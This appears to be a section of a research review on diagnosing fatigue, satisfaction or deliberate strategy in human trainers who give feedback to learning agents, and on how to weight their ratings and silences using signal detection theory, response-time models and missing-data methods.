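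Other studies recorded time without measuring accuracy. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared 60 pairs of stories, and the researchers logged the time spent on each pair to monitor fatigue. They kept the data of one very fast annotator partly because that person's pace stayed steady. A steady pace is some evidence against rushing, but in the Setswana tweet study agreement collapsed after speed had levelled off. Response time is also hard to use as a measure of how strong a preference is, since *ResponseRank* (2025) found only a very weak correlation between the two within individual annotators (a median of −0.08).

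Public datasets can rarely fill the gap. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of annotators, notes that few preference datasets contain each person's labels for items judged by several people. HelpSteer2, for example, gives only combined scores with no annotator identities.

Economists have looked for a loss of sharpness in surveys that ask people to choose between products or journeys. Researchers set the options in advance, so the choices don't have to get closer as the survey goes on. *Seasonality Effects on Consumers Preferences Over Quality Attributes of Different Beef Products* (2019) reports that Hess, Hensher and Daly, in *Not bored yet* (2012), found no clear downward trend in sharpness in any of their studies and pointed out that the standard reference for fatigue relied on a single dataset. But these surveys typically contain about eight questions, so they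 can't show what happens after hundreds of comparisons.

A small study of a different kind of label shows what a direct test could look like. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two people judge whether examples of a rhetorical device in research papers were annoying, with the items in random order and 80 hidden repeats for each person. The first person gave the same label again on 61 repeats and the second on 67. The second person's share of "annoying" labels for recent papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, but stayed flat within each batch. Since the two batches were done on different days, the change looks more like a new standard than fatigue over a session.

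## Measurements that separate the explanations

A tired rater and a more tolerant one can both let more mistakes pass. If an experimenter knows which actions were mistakes, the rater's other errors help distinguish tiredness from tolerance.

### Misses and false alarms

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people decide whether something is present, such as a tumour in an X-ray. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains how the theory applies to long, monotonous tasks. When a rater gives feedback on an agent, criticising a mistake is a hit and letting it pass is a miss. Criticising a correct action is a false alarm, and leaving it alone is a correct rejection.

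According to the theory, the rater forms an impression of how wrong each action is. Mistakes look worse on average, but some look fine, and some correct actions look odd. The rater criticises an action if it looks worse than a certain threshold.

Sensitivity is the *d′* from the experiment with the students watching for zeros, *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate). It is the distance between the average impressions of a mistake and a correct action, relative to how much the impressions vary. The response threshold, written *c*, is how bad an action must look before the rater criticises it:

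*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

A threshold of zero favours neither criticism nor silence. The last column of the table assumes that 10 of every 100 actions are mistakes.

| Rater | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* | Criticisms per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 23 |
| Sensitivity has halved | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| Threshold has risen | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 | 7 |
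| Looks away half the time | 42% | 8% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 11 |

Hits fall in all three of the later cases, so you can't tell from the hit rate alone what went wrong. False alarms are more informative because they rise when the rater loses sensitivity and fall when the rater's threshold goes up. When most actions are correct, a rater who has lost sensitivity criticises the agent more often than before, because there are many correct actions to criticise by mistake.

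The rater in the last row judges as well as ever when looking, but looks only half the time and stays silent otherwise. Under the formulas, this looks like lower sensitivity combined with a higher threshold. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, warn that such lapses are hard to distinguish from real changes in sensitivity and threshold.

False alarms also have to be common enough to count. If a rater hardly ever criticises correct actions to begin with, a higher threshold has almost no false alarms to remove. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that it then can't be distinguished from a loss of sensitivity.

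This problem has helped prolong an old dispute. In 1963, one pair of researchers reported that people on a long watch raised their threshold, and another pair reported that people lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe an early attempt to reconcile such findings, in which the threshold matters more when events come slowly and sensitivity when they come fast. Recent work has challenged the evidence for lost sensitivity, partly because many of the experiments produced few false alarms.

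But a higher threshold doesn't rule out fatigue. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes the view that people on long tasks become more reluctant to respond mainly because their motivation and effort change. A satisfied rater who overlooks small faults would also have a higher threshold, as would a trainer who has decided to criticise only serious mistakes. So a clear fall in sensitivity is better evidence of fatigue than a rise in the threshold, provided the items haven't become harder to judge.

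### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the classic experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

An improving agent creates similar conditions. Suppose it goes from 500 mistakes per 1,000 actions to 10. A rater with the miss rates from that experiment would overlook 35 mistakes at first and 3 later. The share of mistakes that the rater misses would rise from 7% to 30%, even if the rater were fully rested.

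*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were about 1.8 standard deviations higher, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. The true effect on thresholds may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

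The effect was larger when people found out after every trial whether they had been right. People who rate AI systems often don't get this feedback, because nobody has a correct answer to show them. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, the effect disappeared without feedback, and the threshold shifted slightly the other way, though not significantly.

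That opposite shift is stronger in some other tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they would have left out before. A rater watching an improving agent might likewise start to criticise small flaws that once seemed acceptable, which would look just like rising standards. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* also describes how low prevalence can bias judgement in either direction, depending on feedback. These experiments used pictures, so it is still uncertain how strongly either effect applies to people rating a learning agent.

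Adding more raters may not fix the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) examined data from students who looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. This happens because a majority vote magnifies whichever answer is more common. If seven people each independently miss a certain kind of mistake 60% of the time, the majority misses it 71% of the time.

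### What response times add

A rater can become less accurate by taking in less of the evidence or by requiring less of it before choosing. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick choices between two options, separates these causes using the time each choice takes.

In the model, the rater adds up noisy evidence for and against each option. The running total starts at zero and on average moves towards the better option at a speed *v*, called the drift. The rater chooses the better option if the total reaches +*a* first, and the worse one if it reaches −*a* first. The boundary *a* therefore measures caution, or how much evidence the rater wants before deciding. If the noise has a standard size of 1,

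accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*av*))

mean decision time = (*a* / *v*) × tanh(*av*)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as *av* grows. The units of time in the table are arbitrary.

| Rater | Drift *v* | Boundary *a* | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Takes in less evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Settles for less evidence | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
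| Takes in less and settles for slightly less | 0.5 | 0.9 | 71% | 0.76 |

The second and third raters make equally many errors, but one has slowed down and the other is four times as fast. An experimenter who knows both the accuracy and the decision time can calculate the two causes exactly. Accuracy gives the product *av*, which is 0.5 for both raters. The ratio *a*/*v* equals the decision time divided by (2 × accuracy − 1), so it is 0.92/0.46 = 2 for the slow rater and 0.23/0.46 = 0.5 for the fast one. The only values that fit are *a* = 1 and *v* = 0.5 for the slow rater, and *a* = 0.5 and *v* = 1 for the fast one.

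Fatigue could slow raters down or speed them up. An exhausted rater may take in less of what is on the screen, while a bored one may just want to finish. The last row shows that these effects on timing can cancel out, with accuracy falling by 17 points while the pace stays the same. A steady pace, like that of the Setswana annotators in their later batches, is therefore weak evidence against fatigue.

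Some evidence suggests that people react more slowly as they miss more. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people watched a clock for irregular jumps and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Over time, they missed more jumps and reacted to the lights more slowly. Thirty-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both problems.

The drift still reflects both how different the options are and how well the rater takes in the difference. A rater who becomes slower and less accurate may be tired or may be facing closer pairs. To tell which, the experimenter has to compare the rater's earlier and later times on the same pairs, or on pairs of equal difficulty.

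In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use the model to estimate the average preference of many anonymous raters, each of whom may have made only one choice. A choice alone doesn't show how strongly a person prefers an option, but in this model strong preferences tend to produce fast choices. Their method weights each choice according to its response time, then averages the results. They prove that the estimate approaches the true average as the number of choices grows, which an estimate from choices alone may never do.

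A test of the method used 13,793 decisions by 98 people, who chose between a small sum of money now and a larger one later. Including response times improved the estimates slightly but consistently. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction, estimates that used response times reached about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for those that used choices alone.

The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators or over time, and prove that their estimate then approaches the lowest boundary in the group. A minority of hurried raters could therefore determine the estimate for everyone. The researchers suggest estimating a separate boundary for each known group, such as people using the same interface. Time since the start of the session could also define such groups.

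Long texts are also a problem because much of the recorded time is spent reading. The paper accounts for a fixed delay before the decision begins, but a delay that varies between choices is harder to handle. This may help explain why *ResponseRank* found almost no link between response time and strength of preference. Developers can't apply the method to most existing data because the standard preference datasets don't include response times.

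### Watching people read

A record of what a rater read can be more informative than the total time they spent. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 prompts, each with two chatbot answers, so that annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Each of the 300 annotators compared ten pairs of answers, and three annotators judged each pair.

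Annotators reread some of the text in 54% of trials. Those who did were more likely to agree with others about the pair of answers, which suggests they were checking their choice. Switching repeatedly between the two answers was associated with less agreement. Annotators who disagreed with others read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. Slow reading can therefore be a sign of a difficult choice.

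Skipping text is harder to interpret. Annotators often skipped the ends of answers, especially those they rejected, but people who agreed and people who disagreed read almost the same share of the words (58% and 57%). De Langis and colleagues note that someone who reads very little may be careless, or may have seen at once that one answer was much worse.

Ten comparisons are too few to show fatigue developing, and uncovering text with a mouse may itself be tiring. But the same recordings would be useful in a longer session. If people read less and less of equally difficult pairs and make more errors on them, fatigue is a better explanation than a run of easy choices.

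### What each explanation predicts

Experimenters can learn more by changing something and watching how the rater responds. The table applies seven such tests to the three late-stage trainers from the running example. The tired trainer responds to 40% of everything, the satisfied one responds mostly to mistakes, and the third has decided to give only rewards.

| Test | Tired | Satisfied | Rewards only |
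|---|---|---|---|
| Replay early actions | Ignores many actions, good and bad, and contradicts more earlier ratings | Criticises most mistakes and ignores most good actions | Praises some good actions and ignores mistakes |
| Plant errors | Misses many | Criticises most | Criticises none |
| Give breaks at random times | Responds more and judges better | Little change | Little change |
| Show a fresh rater the same items | Fresh rater catches more mistakes | Fresh rater catches about as many | Fresh rater criticises mistakes that the trainer ignored |
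| Announce that silence will count as disapproval | Little lasting change | Praises more | Praises more |
| Announce that silence will count as approval | Little lasting change | Little change | Starts to criticise mistakes |
| Ask why the trainer was silent | "I wasn't paying attention" | "It was good enough" | "I meant that it was wrong" |

A trainer who deliberately gives only punishments would match the satisfied trainer in every row except the last, because both ignore good actions and criticise mistakes. They differ only in whether they intend their silence to tell the learner something.

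The low-prevalence effect complicates the second row, because a rested rater who has seen few mistakes lately may miss planted errors just as a tired one does. A break should help only the tired rater.

### Replayed items and planted errors

An anchor item is an item of known or fixed quality that the experimenter shows at different times. Researchers have already found changes in people's ratings of robot clips and chatbot answers by repeating items. Raters shouldn't be able to recognise the repeats, so the Pac-Man study used mirror images.

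The replayed items should include both good actions and mistakes. The tired trainer, the satisfied one and the one who only gives rewards respond to similar shares of good actions (40%, 36% and 44%) but very different shares of mistakes (40%, 80% and 0%).

Planted errors can directly test whether a trainer is tired or satisfied, but only if there are enough of them. Suppose an experimenter classifies trainers as tired if they criticise fewer than 60% of the planted errors, and as satisfied otherwise. About 17% of tired trainers would be misclassified as satisfied by chance with ten errors, compared with about 6% with 20.

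But adding 20 errors to 100 late actions would raise the share of mistakes from 10% to 25%, which could change how the rater behaves. Epping and colleagues showed such an effect in a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. When the share among the test images with known answers was 50% instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images and raised more false alarms. In that experiment, people found out whether they had been right about each test image.

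Planted targets can change behaviour even without such feedback. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked people to search for two rare letters, then planted extra examples, 80% of which were the same letter. In the ordinary trials, detection of the more frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not significant.

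A rater who keeps encountering one kind of planted error may get better at spotting that kind while still missing others. Experimenters should therefore vary the planted errors and make them resemble the agent's real mistakes. They could also plant more errors as the agent improves, to keep the overall share of mistakes constant. Any later rise in misses could then not be due to mistakes becoming rarer. But this would make the agent seem worse than it is, so a trainer might never be satisfied.

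Airports have long used planting. Becker and colleagues describe a system that projects images of weapons or explosives into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain. The performance data are classified, so researchers can't use them to study how detection changes over a shift.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect in earlier research, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms. In a breast-screening experiment, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over using a second reader.

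When a person is training an agent, the experimenter should keep ratings of planted errors out of the agent's training, because these ratings may have limited the performance of the misbehaving Tetris agent.

### Breaks and fresh raters

The experimenter has to randomize when breaks occur. If raters choose, they may stop when they are tired or when the items become dull, and either could explain a change in feedback after the break.

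Recovery after a break would be evidence of fatigue in the broad sense, which includes boredom, but it wouldn't show that the rater had been exhausted. Klein and Feltmate report that in Mackworth's experiments from the 1940s, either a half-hour break or a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline in detection. A phone call offers little rest, so it may have worked by making people more alert or interested.

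The feedback rate alone isn't a good measure of recovery. After a break, for example, the English mammogram specialists' threshold fell without a clear gain in accuracy. The experimenter should check whether sensitivity improves on items of equal difficulty.

A fresh rater, who has just started the task, can show whether the agent's actions have changed. If the fresh rater responds to the latest actions as rarely as the original trainer does, the trainer's hours on the task probably didn't cause the decline in feedback. If the fresh rater catches many more mistakes, the original trainer may be tired, or may have noticed the mistakes and chosen not to criticise them.

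People rate so differently that one fresh rater isn't enough. An experimenter could recruit a group and randomly assign their starting times, so that both new and long-serving raters judge each stretch of the agent's behaviour. The reversed lists in the English mammogram trial served a similar purpose.

New raters also haven't learned how rare mistakes are. In one experiment, Becker and colleagues gave people 50 practice trials with few targets so that they could adjust their thresholds first. New raters would need a similar warm-up, or the experimenter might mistake the low-prevalence effect for fatigue. In the skin-lesion study, the effects of rare targets carried over from one block of trials to the next, so the original trainer's habits may persist for a while if the agent suddenly gets worse.

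### New instructions and direct questions

An experimenter can separate all three trainers by telling them whether silence will count as approval or disapproval, but only by trying both versions. If silence counts as disapproval, a satisfied trainer has to praise good actions to avoid misleading the agent. A trainer who gives only rewards has to praise more of them, having ignored more than half until then. If silence counts as approval, the reward-only trainer has to start criticising mistakes, and the other two don't have to change.

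Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which gives some support to the prediction that a tired trainer won't change much. But a new rule might prompt a trainer who is bored rather than tired to try harder, at least briefly. The Pac-Man study is the closest test so far, but a better version would keep the standard for each key the same and give the two announcements in random order.

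Asking raters is easy, and it is the only test here that addresses what they intended. The seven people who compared stories for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* filled in a survey afterwards. Four reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed their answers and two said "maybe". All seven were confident in their judgements, but any two of them agreed only about 54% of the time, barely more than chance. The researchers attribute the low agreement mainly to differences in taste.

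People may not know what they have missed, however. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded the gaze, physiological signals and actions of 36 people as they completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident when they missed the hidden defects. Some made only generic checks, and some saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. In a smaller earlier study, people accepted plausible output without checking it properly and realised this only afterwards.

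"It was good enough" is therefore a weak answer if the trainer never noticed the mistake. It would be better to replay an action the trainer ignored and ask first whether anything is wrong with it, then why they said nothing at the time. A trainer who can't find the mistake in the replay probably didn't stay silent on purpose. One who spots it immediately may have been tired, tolerant or strategic, and their answer to the second question can help tell which. These questions should come at the end of the session, because asking them earlier could change how the trainer uses silence.

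Researchers have tried most of these tests separately, but no published study seems to have combined them on people training a learning agent. A small experiment could separate the main possibilities by planting errors throughout the session, giving half the trainers a break at a random time, and later announcing that silence will count as approval. Trainers who miss planted errors but improve after a break were probably tired. Those who improve only after the announcement were probably withholding criticism on purpose. Those who improve after neither may be missing mistakes because mistakes have become rare, or may be too tired for a short break to help. A fresh rater who has warmed up on the task could help settle which.

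## How to weight the feedback under each explanation

Once tests like these have shown why a trainer's feedback fell, the developer has to decide how to treat the missing feedback and how far to trust the late ratings, both of which depend on the cause.

### Tired raters

If a tired trainer overlooks actions at random, the developer should treat the silences as missing data, not as zeros or negative labels. The ratings the trainer does give are still useful, but less so if tiredness has led to more errors.

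For a label with two options, such as "correct" and "wrong", the ideal weight is

weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the rater's current reliability. A label gets a weight of 2.20 at a reliability of 0.9, 0.85 at 0.7, and nothing at 0.5, where the rater is guessing. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this result to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other way of combining votes makes fewer errors.

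The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A rater with a reliability of 0.9 is nine times as likely to call an action correct when it is correct as when it is wrong, so a "correct" label from this rater multiplies the odds that the action is correct by 9. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the developer can add up the weights on each side and accept the side with the larger total.

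Suppose an alert rater with a reliability of 0.9 calls an action correct, and two tired raters with a reliability of 0.7 call it wrong. The tired raters would win a simple majority vote, but the alert rater wins the weighted vote by 2.20 to 1.69. Over many actions, a simple majority of the three would be right 86.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the alert rater alone. Tired raters can still help in larger numbers. With four of them and the alert rater, the weighted vote is right 91.7% of the time and the simple majority 89.0%.

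The formula assumes that raters make errors independently, which Berend and Kontorovich regard as the only truly restrictive assumption. A labelling job can easily break it, for example if all the raters get tired at the end of the same shift. The formula also assumes that correct and wrong actions are equally common, but this is easy to fix. If the agent gets 90% of its actions right, each action starts with 2.20 in its favour. One criticism from a rater with a reliability of 0.7 then lowers the chance that the action was correct only from 90% to 79%.

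A harder problem is that nobody knows *p* exactly. If a rater has passed all ten recent checks, the estimated reliability is 1 and the weight is infinite. For cases with few checks, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a simpler weight, the estimated reliability minus 0.5, which gives 0.5 to a rater who passed ten out of ten and 0.2 to one who passed seven. This is safer, but it can't take full advantage of a single excellent rater. When reliability changes, there are usually few checks to use, because only the recent ones show how well the rater is working now.

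### Satisfied trainers

A satisfied trainer's silence is weak evidence of approval. Its weight is

ln(P(silence | correct) / P(silence | mistake))

In the running example, the satisfied trainer ignores 58 of 90 correct actions and 2 of 10 mistakes, so silence gets a weight of ln(0.644 / 0.2) = 1.17. If the trainer also misjudged one action in ten, the weight would drop to about 0.90. The trainer's silence means only that an action was good enough, so the developer shouldn't use it to choose between two acceptable actions.

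Late criticism should keep its full weight because, though scarce, it concerns the mistakes the agent still makes. Each criticism may even be more informative than before, as with the raters in the signal detection example. The weight of a criticism is the logarithm of the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate.

| Rater | Hits | False alarms | Weight of a criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 1.66 |
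| Sensitivity has halved | 69% | 31% | 0.80 |
| Threshold has risen | 50% | 2.3% | 3.08 |
| Looks away half the time | 42% | 8% | 1.66 |

Each criticism should carry about half as much weight as before if the rater has lost sensitivity, but nearly twice as much if the rater's threshold for criticizing has risen. If the rater looks away half the time, hits and false alarms both halve, so the weight stays the same. A lower feedback rate alone is therefore not a reason to discount the remaining feedback, even when the rater is tired.

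### Trainers with a strategy

If a trainer follows a strategy, the developer should interpret silence by the rule the trainer seems to be using. The trainer who only gives rewards stays silent after 50 of 90 correct actions and all 10 mistakes, so silence has a weight of ln(0.556 / 1) = −0.59, which is mild disapproval. If the trainer changed rules during the session, each stage needs its own weight.

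The strength of ratings needs similar care. If a trainer rates actions by their advantage, early and late ratings measure improvement from different starting points, and averaging them can put actions in the wrong order. In the earlier example with a bad, a mediocre and a good action, the good action was always worth 4 points more than the mediocre one. Suppose the trainer rates 100 actions from the early stage and 100 from the late stage:

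| Action | Early ratings | Late ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 10 ratings of +4.4 | 5 ratings of −3.3 | +1.83 |
| Good | 10 ratings of +8.4 | 90 ratings of +0.7 | +1.47 |

The mediocre action comes out ahead because the good action received most of its ratings late, when there was little left to improve.

COACH avoids this problem by using each rating when it arrives. A developer who stores ratings can either compare only those given close together in time or add back *V*, the agent's average performance when the rating was given. For the mediocre action, 4.4 + 1.6 and −3.3 + 9.3 both give its true value of 6. In practice, the developer would have to estimate *V* as the trainer saw it. If anchor items show that the trainer has become two points stricter about everything, adding two points to the late ratings is enough.

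### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. *Response Aware Model-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2012), a paper on recommender systems, applies the standard classification to ratings:

- Ratings are "missing completely at random" if their absence has nothing to do with the data. A trainer who always ignores 60% of actions, whatever they are, would leave gaps like this.
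- Ratings are "missing at random" if their absence depends only on things that the log records, such as the time since the session began. The name is misleading, since the gaps can follow a clear pattern.
- Ratings are "not missing at random" if their absence depends on something unrecorded, such as what the trainer thought of the action. Satisfied trainers and those who only give rewards leave gaps of this kind.

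Inverse-probability weighting can correct for gaps that depend only on recorded variables. Each rating gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability of a response, so that it also stands in for similar actions that received none. The tired trainer in the running example responded to 80% of actions early in the session and 40% late:

| Stage | Actions that were correct | Rewards | Punishments | Weight | Weighted rewards | Weighted punishments |
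|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 of 100 | 40 | 40 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 50 | 50 |
| Late | 90 of 100 | 36 | 4 | 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 | 90 | 10 |
| Total | 140 of 200 | 76 | 44 | | 140 | 60 |

Without weights, 76 of the 120 ratings are rewards, which suggests that the agent got 63% of its actions right. The weighted figure is 140 of 200, or 70%, which is the true share.

Inverse-probability weighting can raise the weight of a rating that reliability weighting would lower. A tired trainer gives few late ratings, so each has to represent more actions, but those ratings may also be less accurate. If 90% of the late actions were correct and the trainer's late reliability were 0.7, the trainer would call only 66% of the late actions correct (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Giving every late rating a weight of 2.5 would not change that percentage. A developer who knew the reliability could recover the true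 share as (0.66 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.9.

Very low response rates also make the weights extreme. If people react to 0.1% of a chatbot's messages, each reaction has to represent a thousand messages, so a few unusual users can change the result.

### Why the log is not enough

Inverse-probability weighting fails when silence depends on what the trainer thought of the action. The true share of correct actions is 90% for each of the three trainers. If a developer weights every late rating by 2.5, the estimated share is 90% for the tired trainer, 80% for the satisfied one and 100% for the one who only gives rewards.

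For the satisfied trainer, rewards need a weight of 90/32 = 2.81 and punishments need a weight of 10/8 = 1.25. But to calculate these weights, the developer would need to know how many of the ignored actions were correct, which is what the developer wanted to use the weights to find out. The trainer who only gives rewards never responds to mistakes, so there are no punishments to weight.

The satisfied trainer's late log contains 32 rewards, 8 punishments and 60 silences. Even if every rating is right, the number of correct actions could be anything from 32, if all the ignored actions were mistakes, to 92, if none were. Each of these totals is consistent with some pair of response rates, one for correct actions and one for mistakes. A log ten times as long with the same proportions would leave the same range, 32% to 92%.

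Morandi and Viswanathan partly address this problem by sorting conversations by topic, then weighting each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings. This helps if people rate some topics more often than others, but not if they rate bad answers more often than good ones within a topic. In their simulations, estimates from the raw ratings were off by 25 to 43 percentage points, and sorting by topic made them much more accurate only when combined with the outside information mentioned earlier.

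Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train two models together. One predicts the probability *y* that a user likes an answer, and the other predicts the probability *t* that the user would act on that opinion, for example by copying the answer. If the user doesn't copy it, the probability that they liked it anyway is

*y*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *yt*)

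Suppose *y* is 0.8. In casual conversation, where people seldom copy anything, *t* might be 0.1, and there is still a 78% chance that the user liked an uncopied answer. For factual questions, where *t* might be 0.9, the chance is only 29%. The method then trains the reward model on these probabilities, so an uncopied answer counts partly as a positive example and partly as a negative example.

Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if these probabilities are right. But a log of copies can be used to estimate only the product *yt*. If 80% of people like an answer and 10% of those people would copy it, the copy rate is 8%. The rate is also 8% if 10% like it and 80% of those would copy it. To separate these cases, the method needs assumptions about how liking and copying vary between answers. The researchers tested it on three existing preference datasets with simulated user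 behaviour, so the tests don't show whether those assumptions hold for real users.

A more dependable solution is to collect ratings for a random sample of items. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues did this with users of an online radio service in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012). Ratings of randomly chosen songs differed markedly from ratings of songs users had chosen to rate, and many users said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Modelling why ratings were missing significantly improved predictions for the random songs.

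A developer could likewise pick some of a trainer's silences at random and ask the trainer to judge the action that preceded each one. With 20 judgements, the estimated share of correct actions would typically be off by about 7 percentage points, and with 100 by about 3. This works whatever the cause of the silence, as long as the trainer is alert enough to answer accurately.

### When the cause is uncertain

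Often the developer will have only a rough idea of why a trainer is silent. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 that the trainer is tired, 0.3 that they are satisfied and 0.2 that they are only giving rewards. In the running example, all three ignore 60 of 100 late actions, so a silence doesn't make any of the explanations more likely. The chance that an ignored action was correct is the average of the three earlier results, weighted by these probabilities:

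0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.967 + 0.2 × 0.833 = 0.907

Before the silence, the chance was 0.90. This silence has a weight of about 0.08, compared with 2.20 for a label from a rater with 0.9 reliability.

Silence provides so little information because the effects of two of the explanations nearly cancel out. Satisfaction would raise the chance by 1/15, and a rewards-only rule would lower it by the same amount. If *s* and *r* are the probabilities of these two explanations, the chance is 0.90 + (*s* − *r*)/15.

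Silences from one trainer share a cause, so they are not independent evidence, and 29 of them may not add up to one good label, as a simple count would suggest. If the trainer only gives rewards, all 29 suggest a mistake. Finding the cause is a better use of effort than adding up silences, because it helps to interpret all of them at once.

### What a wrong guess costs

The harm from misreading silence depends on who is silent. The table shows the average label that correct actions and mistakes would receive late in the running example, counting approval as +1 and disapproval as −1.

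| Trainer | Silence counted as approval | Silence left out | Silence counted as disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | Correct +1.00, mistakes +0.20 | Correct +1, mistakes −1 | Correct −0.20, mistakes −1.00 |
| Satisfied | Correct +1.00, mistakes −0.60 | Correct +1, mistakes −1 | Correct −0.29, mistakes −1.00 |
| Rewards only | Correct +1.00, mistakes +1.00 | Correct +1, no labels for mistakes | Correct −0.11, mistakes −1.00 |

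If the developer treats a tired trainer's silence as approval, the average mistake gets a positive label, because the trainer overlooked six out of ten mistakes. Early in the session, when the trainer responded to 80% of actions, the average label for a mistake would have been −0.60. A reward model trained on the whole session could therefore learn that the agent's late mistakes were better than its early ones, even though only the trainer's attention had changed.

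The worst error in the table is counting silence as approval when the trainer only gives rewards. Every action, right or wrong, then gets +1, so the agent can't learn anything from the labels.

Counting silence as disapproval gives correct actions a negative average for all three trainers, because each ignores more than half of the correct actions. An agent can still learn from the difference between −0.11 and −1, but only if it compares actions with each other instead of avoiding everything with a negative label.

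Leaving silence out produces no wrong labels here, because the example assumes trainers judge correctly. The developer loses any information in the 60 silences, which matters most with the trainer who only gives rewards. But this loss is usually smaller than the loss from guessing wrong, as it was in the simulations by Loftin and colleagues.

A wrong diagnosis also affects how much weight the trainer's explicit ratings get. If a developer mistakes a satisfied trainer for a tired one and assumes a reliability of 0.7 instead of 0.9, each late criticism loses more than 60% of its weight. A developer can also trust a tired trainer too much, for example by mistaking careless criticism for rising standards.

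*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) shows how harmful unreliable guidance can be. In the study, a simulated robot learned to clean a table while another program sometimes told it what to do next. When the advice was right 95% of the time, the robot learned about as well as with perfect advice. At 80%, it did about as well as a robot with no advice. At 75%, more frequent advice slightly lowered its reward.

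Robots that followed poor advice only a quarter of the time did much better than those that always obeyed. Ignoring some of the advice has a similar effect to giving it less weight. But in this task, a single wrong action could end the attempt with a penalty, and the advice replaced the robot's own choice instead of rating it, so ratings that are right 80% of the time could still be quite useful elsewhere.

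### Tracking reliability as it changes

Reliability weights depend on an accurate estimate of *p*, which has to change when the rater's reliability does. *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) estimates *p* with a particle filter. The filter keeps many guesses about a rater's reliability, lets them shift over time and gives more weight to those that fit the latest evidence.

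Suppose there are three equally likely guesses of the rater's accuracy, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, which average 0.7. If the rater then gets an item wrong, the probabilities of these guesses become 0.11, 0.33 and 0.56, and the estimate drops to 0.61.

Donmez and colleagues use such estimates to decide whom to ask next. Their method predicted the true labels significantly better than taking the majority answer from all annotators. It also tracked annotators' accuracy quite well without any known answers. But a method that relies only on the labels could miss a decline if all the annotators got worse in the same way.

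Known answers are a firmer check, but they are expensive. Jung and Lease (2015) studied when to use them in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*. Their data came from 49 crowd workers, who each gave about 134 labels judging whether web pages were relevant to a search. For each worker, a model predicted whether the next label would be correct. With fewer than 25 known answers, spreading some of them through the session tended to work better than using them all at the start.

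Between checks, Jung and Lease use the worker's last measured accuracy, but trust it less and less. In one version, the first unchecked label counts fully in updating the model, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on until the next check. Using unchecked labels this way improved predictions more than adding one more known answer did.

### Handing work to a person who may be tired

An AI system can also use a person's changing reliability to decide whether to ask them. In "learning to defer", the system either answers or passes the case to a human expert. The best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system. Most such methods assume that the expert's reliability never changes.

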